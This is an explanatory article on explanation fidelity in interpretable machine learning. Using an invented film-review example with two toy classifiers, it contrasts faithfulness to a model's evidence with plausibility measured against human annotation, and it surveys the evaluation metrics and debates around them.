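# Explanation fidelity: what it means for an explanation to reflect the evidence a model used

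## What an explanation of a prediction claims

Explanation fidelity is how accurately an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction states the evidence the model used. Many papers call it faithfulness. It is studied in interpretable machine learning, a field that exists because neural networks contain too many numbers for anyone to read a reason directly from them. Researchers disagree about what to check an explanation against. The options include the model's own workings, the evidence that people marked as relevant, the process that generated the data, and an observer's success in predicting the model's behaviour.

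### Models, predictions and explanations

A trained model is a function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. In classification, each example pairs an input, such as the text of a film review, with a label, such as "negative". For a new input, the model returns a prediction, usually a probability for each possible label. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas researchers have proposed for the properties of explanations, uses f for the model, x for the input and f(x) for the prediction.

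An explanation, E(f, x) in their notation, is information for the user about how that output came about. The method that produces it is called the explainer, and is often a separate program from the model. Some explainers build a simple stand-in for the model, such as a short decision tree, and others pick out representative examples from the data. A language model can also explain its own answer in writing, which is called a self-explanation. The most common form for text classifiers is feature attribution, which scores each of the input's K parts for its importance to the prediction. Software typically displays the scores as a heat map, with the high-scoring words shaded. This is a local explanation, as defined in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019), because it concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns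 how the model works overall.

A human rationale, which papers also call an annotation, is the set of words that a person marked as supporting the correct label. It can look identical to an attribution on the screen. According to the research centre DFKI's online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, researchers sometimes ask annotators to justify a decision or highlight the features they consider relevant, and sometimes reuse marks that people made for another purpose, such as boxes around objects in photographs, as an approximation to human reasoning. Unlike an attribution, which depends on f as well as x, a human rationale depends on the input and its label, and the annotator doesn't need to know anything about the model.

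### One review and two models

An invented film review reads, "The plot is dull and the acting wooden. 3/10." Its correct label is "negative". An annotator went through many reviews, marking the words that supported each label, and in this one marked only "dull".

Two models classify the review. Model R gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if the text contains a low rating, and 0.5 otherwise. Model W gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if the text contains "dull" or "wooden", and 0.5 otherwise. There are only two labels, so a probability of 0.5 favors neither. Both models return 0.95 for this review, so we can't distinguish them by their answers to it. We know what evidence each model used because the example states their rules, but we seldom have that certainty with real networks.

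R is crude, but some trained models resemble it. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a large network on reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), where it classified 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. They then looked for small edits that would flip its predictions. Their method masks the words that most affect the network's output, and a second language model fills the gaps with text suited to the opposite label. The prediction flipped for every IMDB review they tried, after changes that averaged about 17% of the review's length in words. The edits showed that the network relied heavily on numerical ratings in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also describe how altering the rating often flips the predicted label.

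Such ratings are common enough to be useful to a model. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports that at least 12% of IMDB reviews contain one. They also predict the label very reliably. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022), an automatic search for telltale phrases found 429 examples with a low rating such as "3/10", and 96.8% of those were labeled negative.

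Even a correlation that strong does not show that any particular model uses the rating. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether models rely on such patterns. Its software proposes surface patterns, keeps the ones statistically associated with a label, edits each pattern out of real texts while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the model's probability for that label falls. On a dataset of sentence pairs, nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT but only six did for RoBERTa, although both networks had trained on the same data. On sentiment data, the software found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. This is evidence against treating R as a description of sentiment classifiers in general, so reliance on ratings has to be established separately for each model. It does not refute Ross and colleagues, who studied a different trained network, and an automatic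 search can rule out only the patterns it proposes.

### Four questions about one highlighted word

Suppose a screen shows the review with the word "dull" shaded. A viewer could take the shading to show why the label is correct, what an annotator noticed, what influenced the model's prediction, or what a reader would find convincing.

The reasons a label is correct concern the review and its writer, and they would hold even if no model existed. They include the words "dull" and "wooden" and, more awkwardly, the rating. In *Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment classification, Pang and colleagues (2002) used a program to extract reviewers' own ratings and convert them into labels, so they didn't have to label the 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by hand. In such a corpus, "negative" nearly means "given a low rating". A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training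 data but is not a proper reason for it. Whether "3/10" is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. It is one if the model is meant to judge the tone of prose, but it may be the best reason available if the model only needs to recover the score.

The record contains only "dull", so we can't tell from it whether the annotator overlooked "wooden" or thought one word was enough.

What produced the prediction is a fact about f. A correct answer lists the model-intrinsic evidence, meaning the parts of the input, or the internal states computed from them, that produced the output, whether or not they are good reasons. For R this evidence is "3/10", so the highlight on "dull" is wrong. For W it includes "dull" and "wooden", either of which would have been enough alone, so the same highlight is at least partly right, even though the review, label, annotation and prediction are unchanged.

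How convincing an explanation is depends on its audience. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want a detailed explanation for safety reasons, while the driver wants one short enough to take in while driving. A reader of the film review may well find "dull" convincing, since people do pan films for dull plots, but that doesn't show whether the model was R or W.

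Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the evidence the model used, while plausibility usually means how convincing the explanation is to people. In their opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the terms in much this way and argue that fidelity should be judged by the model alone. They observe that many papers conflate the two or don't say which one they mean. Part of the confusion comes from measurement. Researchers often score plausibility by overlap with human annotation, using the marks of a few annotators as a proxy for what readers in general would accept. DFKI classifies comparison with human annotation as a measure of plausibility because the marks reflect human expectations, not the model's decision-making.

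Neither property depends on the prediction being right. If R were given a rave review that quoted somebody else's "3/10", it would wrongly answer "negative", but an explanation that cited the rating would have full fidelity. The damaging combination is high plausibility with low fidelity. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a method that users trust but that is neither accurate nor faithful as a possible "worst-case scenario", because it gives convincing explanations for inaccurate or biased predictions.

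### Where the words come from

The machine-learning term "faithful interpretability" probably did not come from mathematical logic, although Jacovi and Goldberg trace it, "to our knowledge", to a book on that subject, *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, edited by Harrington, Morley and colleagues (1985). In logic, one formal theory interprets another if it proves a suitable translation of each of the other's theorems. The interpretation is faithful if the first theory proves the translation of a sentence only when the second theory proves the sentence itself. Visser (2018), in *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle*, cites a chapter of the 1985 book for Friedman's theorem about when such interpretations exist. The logicians' phrase is older than the book, as it appears in the title of Kreisel and Feferman's (1962) paper *1-Consistency and Faithful Interpretations*.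 None of this work concerns trained models or their predictions, so the shared word is probably a coincidence.

"Fidelity" has a clearer history. In the 1990s several groups were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree to imitate its answers. They judged the trees on accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy was the percentage of test examples that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity was the percentage on which the tree and the network gave the same classification. They found comprehensibility hard to measure and used the size of the tree. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four datasets. Accuracy can be higher than fidelity. On the dataset with the lowest fidelity, a set of DNA sequences,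 the tree was correct on 87.6% of test examples but agreed with the network on 85.7%.

Fidelity in this older sense is agreement between outputs. R and W give the same output for the review of the dull and wooden film, so each would count as a perfect copy of the other on that review. The later sense is stricter because it concerns the evidence behind an output.

Herman (2017) made the contrast with persuasion prominent in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a position paper that treats "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms. A descriptive strategy produces explanations with the greatest fidelity that their format allows, such as a decision tree of a fixed depth. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Herman argued, without running an experiment, that people trust and understand a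 model more readily when it matches their expectations, so a test that relies on users' reactions can reward an explanation for resembling a user's mistaken picture of the model. Journals and conferences would then publish the methods that score well, other researchers would imitate them, and the bias would accumulate without anyone intending it. One remedy Herman proposed was to build the descriptive explanation first and simplify it for the user in a separate step, so that the loss of fidelity stays visible.

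In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin and colleagues repeated the warning about persuasive systems but used a different pair of terms. The main pairs correspond roughly as follows.

| Work | Accuracy about the model | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik | fidelity | comprehensibility |
| Herman | descriptive | persuasive |
| Gilpin and colleagues | completeness | interpretability |
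| Yang and colleagues | fidelity | persuasibility |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithfulness | plausibility |

The terms in a column are related but not synonymous. For example, a small decision tree may be easy to follow and persuade nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg list other names for faithfulness or something close to it, including accountability, transparency, descriptive accuracy, robustness and trustworthiness. The last of these can mislead, because *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* defines a trustworthy method as one that its users do in fact trust, which puts the word on the other side of the table. Subhash and colleagues found the same inconsistency in the mathematics, where the same property is called robustness in one paper and stability in another, and may even be called fidelity in a third.

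Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that most work still defines faithfulness informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, and they propose formal conditions. They also point out that some familiar tools establish little about that reasoning. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal states, can show that information is present there without showing that the network uses it. A feature attribution often measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, and this sensitivity may not match the effect of a change that a person would care about, such as deleting the rating from a review.

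## The view that fidelity answers only to the model

The same highlight on "dull" is wrong for model R and partly right for model W, so it seems that only the model determines whether an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg defend this position in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Researchers still use nearly the same wording, as in the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

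American credit law contains a similar standard. A lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a demand for fidelity to the lender's model. A low income might be a good reason to refuse a loan, but the lender can't cite it if the model never scored income.

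On this view, fidelity is a purely descriptive standard. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates the question of whether an explanation correctly reports what a model computes from the question of whether the model is a reliable guide to the world. The answer to the second question depends on the model's record of predictions. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) concludes that a full and valid explanation can describe a model that is wrong about the world.

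### Why agreement with annotation cannot measure fidelity

The main argument for the view involves a model f, an input x and the correct label y. The true explanation, T(f, x), depends on the model and the input, while an annotation, A(x, y), depends on the input and the label. To score an explanation E against the annotation, a researcher computes some measure of overlap, S(E, A(x, y)), which does not depend on f. If the researcher replaces f with another model and keeps E fixed, E may go from true to false but its score can't change, so the score does not measure fidelity.

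In the film review, the annotator marked only "dull". The score is the number of words that appear in both the explanation and the annotation, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Explanation | Score against the annotation | As an explanation of R | As an explanation of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3/10" | 0 | correct | wrong |
| "dull" | 1 | wrong | partly correct |
| "dull", "wooden" | 0.5 | wrong | correct |

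For R, the true explanation gets the lowest possible score and a false one gets the highest. For W, the complete explanation gets half the score of the incomplete one. The score column is the same whichever model we are explaining.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), makes the same argument about images. Some researchers had scored heat maps by how well they matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. That comparison uses the image and its annotation but leaves out the model. If a classifier recognises cars by the road behind them, a heat map that misses the car may be the better explanation. Shanklin and colleagues formally define a measure of fidelity as one that depends on the model's score for the original input or for an altered one, which excludes overlap with annotation.

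The argument is about a fixed explanation. In practice, an explainer whose output depends on the model would produce different highlights for R and W, which would get different scores. But the difference in scores would only reflect which highlight looked more like the annotation.

The argument also does not prove that agreement with human annotation is worthless as a clue. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) side with Jacovi and Goldberg in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, but they concede that many explainers never have access to human annotations. If such an explainer's output resembles them anyway, the resemblance may well come from the model. How much weight this deserves depends on whether models tend to use the evidence that people use, and their own experiment gives some reason to doubt it. They trained a network on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions,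 and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the answer options, the network gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person could hardly answer without the question, so an annotator would probably mark words in it, yet for many of these unchanged predictions an explanation that ignored the question could still be accurate.

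This result is only suggestive. An unchanged answer shows that the network didn't need the question, but the network may still have used the question when it was present, just as W uses "dull" in a review that also contains "wooden".

The master's thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) gives further reasons against scoring explanations by features that experts have picked out. Some networks play chess and Go better than any person, so human reasons are a poor guide to how those networks choose moves. Experts can also overlook features that predict the outcome. Explanations are especially useful when a model relies on something people would not have thought of, but scoring them against an expert's list would count them as errors.

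### The guidelines and their reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg turned their position into five guidelines for researchers, the most general of which is to state whether a test measures fidelity or plausibility. Their example is a program trained on explanations written by people and then used to explain another model's decisions. It learns what people's explanations look like, but nothing in its training ensures that its text matches the other model's reasoning. A judge who read such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take it as the actual basis of the prediction.

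Two guidelines exclude people's opinions about what makes a good explanation. The first is that evaluations of fidelity should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. To judge whether an explanation is correct, a person would already have to understand the model, and someone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to train or grade an explainer with. People can judge whether an explanation seems reasonable, which is plausibility. They can also still run experiments under this guideline. A researcher who deletes "3/10" from the input and records the new output is measuring the model's response, whatever the researcher thinks of the rating as a reason.

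The second is that evaluation should not use gold labels, the answers that people have recorded as correct. Gold labels bring in beliefs about what the model should have done, and we need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes. The problem is clearest when the model misclassifies a review, because the annotation then lists reasons for an answer the model did not give.

Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth guideline is to test the claim that a model is inherently interpretable, as one would any other claim. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many language models that computes how much weight to give each word when processing the others. Several researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation before experiments cast doubt on their fidelity. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) supports the warning, reporting that many inherently interpretable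 designs turned out not to give faithful explanations. The last guideline is not to infer fidelity from how well people perform a task with an explanation's help, since a useful explanation can still misdescribe the model.

### Model relativism

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) use the term "model relativism" for the principle that explanations should depend on the model they explain. When the model changes, an evaluation metric should not always give its best score to the same explanation as before.

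Rawal and colleagues demonstrate a violation with the two-input model y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂. An explanation assigns an importance to each input, (i₁, i₂). Existing benchmarks treat the coefficients, here (0.7, 0.3), as the correct importances and compare the explanation with them, for example by the order of the features or their signs. Any explanation in which i₁ is larger than i₂ and both are positive gets full marks. They then replaced the coefficients with (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01). No explanation's score changed, although the first coefficient is 99 times the second in one of these models and almost equal to it in another.

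The demonstration is narrower than the principle. The reference comes from the model itself, so the scores would change if the second coefficient became larger than the first. They stay the same across these four models because the metrics use only order and sign, not size. A metric that compared sizes would distinguish the models. Human annotation fails more completely, since no change to the coefficients could alter it.

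*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. One lending model might use an applicant's sex while another with nearly the same outputs does not, and a bank choosing between them would want explanations that reveal the difference. If researchers score explanations against one fixed reference for each applicant, they reward explainers for giving the same explanation of every model in the set. Rawal and colleagues propose a metric, AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the features it ranks highest predict the model's outputs.

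### Three assumptions behind existing tests

Researchers who agree that an explanation should be judged only against the model must still decide how to compare the two. They can't observe a network's reasoning directly, so they test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, and an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the model's. Craven and Shavlik used "fidelity" to mean this agreement between predictions.

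The first kind of refutation is risky. Imagine a test set in which every review that contains "dull" or "wooden" also has a low rating, and no other review does. R and W would make the same predictions on the whole set. A researcher who relied on the model assumption would then reject an explainer for explaining them differently, even though they work differently. The same problem arises with real models in Rashomon sets, where model relativism and the model assumption conflict.

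A stricter condition avoids the clash. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires identical attributions only for networks whose outputs are equal for all possible inputs. R and W don't qualify, because they give different answers to a review that contains a rating and neither of the two words. The drawback is that researchers can seldom establish that two separately trained networks agree on every input.

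The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer fails if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs. One such failure is enough to show that an explainer is unfaithful, but proving that it is faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs.

Ju and colleagues object that the explanation may have changed because the model's reasoning did. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since two unrelated processes that choose at random between two labels will agree half the time. Even without randomness, Model W's reasoning can change while its output stays the same. Changing "dull" to "slow" barely alters the review's meaning and leaves the output at 0.95. But the evidence was "dull" and "wooden" before the change and is only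 "wooden" after it, so a perfectly accurate explainer would fail the test.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps depend on it because they give each word a single number, which can't show that two words act together. The usual test is to erase words and measure the fall in the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness is the fall when we remove the cited words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only the cited words, and it should be small. For R, the rating "3/10" does well on both measures. Removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 0.45, and keeping only the rating leaves the probability at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0.

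On model W, the highlight "dull" fails the comprehensiveness test but passes the sufficiency test. Removing "dull" changes nothing, because "wooden" is enough without it, so comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for an irrelevant word like "plot". Keeping only "dull" also changes nothing, which is a perfect result for sufficiency.

### What an explanation claims about the model

Shanklin and colleagues explain well why this happens. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the marked words, or that the marked words are enough to support it. W's prediction doesn't depend on "dull", but "dull" is enough to support it. The model's behaviour determines whether each claim is true, but which meaning applies depends on what people use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, of whether attributions predict changes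 in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg soon reached a related conclusion about their own definition. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examined systems in which one component selects some words and a second predicts from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component received nothing else. However, the first component could reach a decision itself and encode it in the selection, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other.

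To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier to guess such a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for one system and 54.2% for another. They accept that this doesn't prove the systems used the code, but it shows that the information was available and that the accepted definition would count the highlights as faithful even if the words' meaning had played no part.

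Their revised definition requires that an explanation accurately describe what caused the decision and that the model behave in the way people will naturally take the explanation to mean. Readers therefore help determine what an explanation means, but its truth depends only on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as the remedy because, they argue, readers want to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it was right.

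### If we knew the evidence, would we need an explanation?

The argument against human judges also applies to the standard itself. It seems we can check an explanation against the evidence a model used only if we already know that evidence, and then we don't need the explanation. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes this as a contradiction, because if we could extract the true importance of each feature from a black box, we would have no reason to call it a black box. Mucsányi and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem.

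One reply is that checking a claim takes less knowledge than producing a full explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) defines a claim as directly verifiable if the result of some query to the model determines whether the claim is true. For example, we can check the claim "Without the rating, the model would no longer favor 'negative'" by deleting the rating and running the model, without knowing anything else about how the model works. But these checks settle only narrow questions about particular edits. No single query settles the broader claim that the model answered "negative" because of the rating.

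Another reply is to test explainers on models we understand before using them on models we don't. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable of the existing methods. In logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, the logarithm of the odds is the sum of each feature's value times its weight, so these terms can serve as the true importances for a given prediction. Model R fits this form. Without a low rating, the odds of "negative" are 1 to 1, and with one they are 19 to 1, so the rating contributes ln 19, or about 2.94, and every other word contributes 0. We can therefore tell, without asking an annotator, that an explainer is wrong if it gives "dull" the highest score for R.

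W does not fit, because the effects of "dull" and "wooden" are not additive. This illustrates a limitation Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, that researchers must define the true importances separately for each class of model. An explainer that succeeds on simple models may also fail on the complex ones it was built for. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also tests explainers on models whose features contribute separately.

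The objection is right that explanations of a large network can't be checked against a complete account of how it works, because nobody has one. This makes fidelity hard to measure, but it doesn't justify measuring something else under the same name.

### A strange model or a bad explainer

A more practical difficulty is that when an explanation looks odd, either the model or the explainer may be at fault. Suppose an explainer highlights "3/10" for a trained network whose rules we don't know. The network may rely on ratings, or the explainer may be defective and the network may use the prose as we would. The highlight is the same in either case. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of separated the faults of a model from the faults of an attribution method, or from side effects of altering the input. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and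 finds it in nearly every kind of evaluation.

An explanation can look ordinary without reflecting the evidence a model used. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after mislabeling 10% of the training pictures. They compared its heat maps for the mislabeled pictures with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked alike, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99 for every explainer tested. The explainers may have missed a real difference between the models. Or both models may have used the same parts of each picture and only learned to attach different labels to them, in which case the explainers were right.

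If we count every departure from human annotation as the explainer's error, we assume that the model uses the evidence people would use. Whether it does is what we wanted to learn from the explanation. If R were a real network, judging by annotation would lead us to discard the accurate explainer and keep one that hid the network's reliance on ratings.

One better way to assign the blame is to look for behaviour that would be a fault in an explainer whatever model it was explaining. Sundararajan and colleagues propose axioms for this purpose. Under one axiom, if an input differs from a neutral baseline in one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must receive some credit. They test a common method that scores a feature by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from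 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method gives x no credit. The explainer is clearly at fault, because x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe a similar check for large networks, in which researchers gradually replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and watch whether the explanations change. Heat maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, showed the object's outline throughout, which suggests that they reflected the picture much more than the model. The check needs some care, because a randomised network still retains some usable information about the picture. With only its final layer trained, such a network can classify 4% of pictures correctly on a test with 1,000 categories, where guessing would give 0.1%. Researchers can therefore reasonably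 expect the explanation to change, but not to become meaningless.

These checks can expose a bad explainer, but passing them doesn't show that a particular odd explanation is right. To test that explanation, researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave and then run the model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports attributions for three question-answering models that gave surprisingly little weight to important words in the questions. The researchers used this finding to design altered inputs to expose the weakness. The alterations worked, which was evidence that the attributions were right and the models themselves were strange.

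The equivalent for our unknown network would be to delete "3/10" from the review. If the probability of "negative" fell sharply, we would have good reason to believe the highlight. If it didn't change, we would have reason to doubt the explainer, though the network might have had a second, sufficient piece of evidence. We could look for one by deleting other words along with the rating, but the more we deleted, the less the network's input would look like a review.

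## The view that human annotation can serve as the reference

Comparing a highlight with a human annotation doesn't require deleting anything from the review, so researchers never feed the model unnatural text. They can also reuse the same annotations for every explainer. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) takes human rationales as "the ground truth for explaining a decision".

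Human annotation can't define fidelity, because the annotation of the film review is the same whether R or W classified it. A weaker claim, which Ju and colleagues partly concede, is easier to defend. If accurate models usually rely on the evidence that people use, an explainer's agreement with people is a sign that it describes the model correctly. The dispute is then about how well annotation substitutes for model-intrinsic evidence.

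### How researchers score agreement

The score computed earlier for the film review, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, is called intersection over union. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, applies it to stretches of text so that a partial match earns some credit. The benchmark also includes token F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked) and recall (the share of the annotator's words that the explanation highlighted). If an explanation highlights "dull" and "wooden" and the annotator marked only "dull", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, F1 is 2/3, and intersection over union is 1/2.

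Some overlap occurs by chance. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) picked as many random words as the annotators had marked and got an F1 of 0.27. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and comes to 0.61 for "dull" and "wooden". For explainers that score every word, many researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a word the annotator marked scores higher than an unmarked one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

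For images, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. An explainer scores a hit if the brightest point of its heat map lies on an annotated object of the right class, and a miss otherwise. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows an error of 15 pixels and averages the hit rate over classes. Zhang and colleagues designed the game to test how well heat maps locate objects in crowded scenes, which is different from testing what evidence the classifier used.

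The practice is common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explainers. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023), 181 of those papers included a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of the 181 scored plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria. The count doesn't show how many of the 68 took the score as a sign of fidelity. Some may have scored plausibility only to check whether people would accept the explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review, gives such acceptance as a reason for keeping plausibility on its list of criteria.

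### From an accurate model to shared evidence

Researchers who study graph neural networks (GNNs) make the clearest case for the view. These networks classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. To test explainers, researchers often generate artificial graphs whose label depends on a motif, such as a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The motif then serves as the annotation. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) define plausibility as agreement with a concept that "an accurate GNN is expected to have learned".

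1. The annotation marks the features that make the label correct.
2. A model that is nearly always right has probably learned to use those features, since little else would predict the label so well.
3. The explainer works from the model and has never seen the annotation.
4. If its highlights match the annotation anyway, it probably found those features in the model.

How much a match with the human annotation should persuade us that an explainer is faithful depends on two probabilities. Let m be the chance that the model used the marked features, which is roughly how often a faithful explainer would match the annotation. Let q be the chance that an explainer that ignored the model would match it. A match multiplies the odds that the explainer is faithful by m/q. If m is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the odds triple. If m is 0.6 and q is 0.8, they fall by a quarter. The second case is realistic for photographs,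 where a program that only traces edges will outline the object. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives edge detectors as an example of a plausible "explanation" that may have nothing to do with the model.

*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) applies similar reasoning to the pointing game. Existing explainers score highly on it, which suggests that classifiers rely largely on the objects, so a useful new explainer should score about as well. The paper concedes that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. It advises against making the game the main criterion.

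### When the inference holds

Researchers who rely on this argument usually restrict it to cases where the model does well. Longa and colleagues discarded every network with a training accuracy below 95% and explained only correct predictions. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) compares explanations with human scores only for spam filtering and sentiment analysis, which people do well, and only where the classifier gave its answer a probability above 0.9. It leaves out a task that people had gotten right about 55% of the time.

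Accuracy supports the second step only if the test data contain no other good predictor of the label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut, such as a colored square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. Networks trained with a more reliable shortcut were more accurate on test pictures where it was just as reliable, but less accurate on pictures where the researchers assigned it at random. R would likewise score well on any set of film reviews in which most writers gave a rating.

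A network can be perfectly accurate without using the annotated feature, even when no shortcut is available. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports a case that Faber and colleagues described in 2021. A network that must distinguish motif A from motif B can check only for B and output "A" by default, using bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input. A faithful explainer would then not highlight A.

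The annotation may also contain more than the network needs. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house motif led a network to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If a network used only the triangle, a faithful explainer would score lower for leaving out the rest of the house. In other benchmarks, a random node or link can pass for the right explanation, which makes q high. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid both problems, and also the problem of networks too weak to have learned the motif.

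Outside such artificial data, the second step seems to be roughly true, with many exceptions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that vision models rely mainly on relevant concepts, but that many decisions also depend on irrelevant context. CLIP did best and VGG worst. For language models, the most direct support comes from Fayyaz and colleagues, who trained Llama-3 further on e-SNLI and then masked the words that people had marked. Its answer changed 62% of the time, compared with 37% when they masked the same number of random words. People had a fairly good idea of which words mattered to this model, even though they had marked them without reference to it.

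### Jin and colleagues' six premises

Jin and colleagues list six common reasons for scoring plausibility and argue that none justifies using it as a criterion. Their main objections assume that the explainers are already reasonably faithful, so the critique is more about what plausibility adds to fidelity than whether it indicates fidelity.

One premise of this view is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. Jin and colleagues accept this but point out that implausible explanations can be just as clear. In their example, a classifier identifies a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heat map over the flower would puzzle a user, but adding a caption that names the flower makes the reasoning obvious, however odd it is. A defender of the view can agree, since the example shows only that other things can also make an explanation understandable.

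Another premise is that plausibility makes a system more transparent. Jin and colleagues address this with a causal diagram in which the plausibility score depends on the explanation and the human rationale, while the fidelity score depends on the explanation and the model. They conclude that, given the explanation, one score carries no information about the other. But this follows only if nothing else connects the rationale to the model. The defender's whole case is that they are connected because the annotator and the model have both learned to recognise what makes a review negative, and the diagram leaves out this disputed connection.

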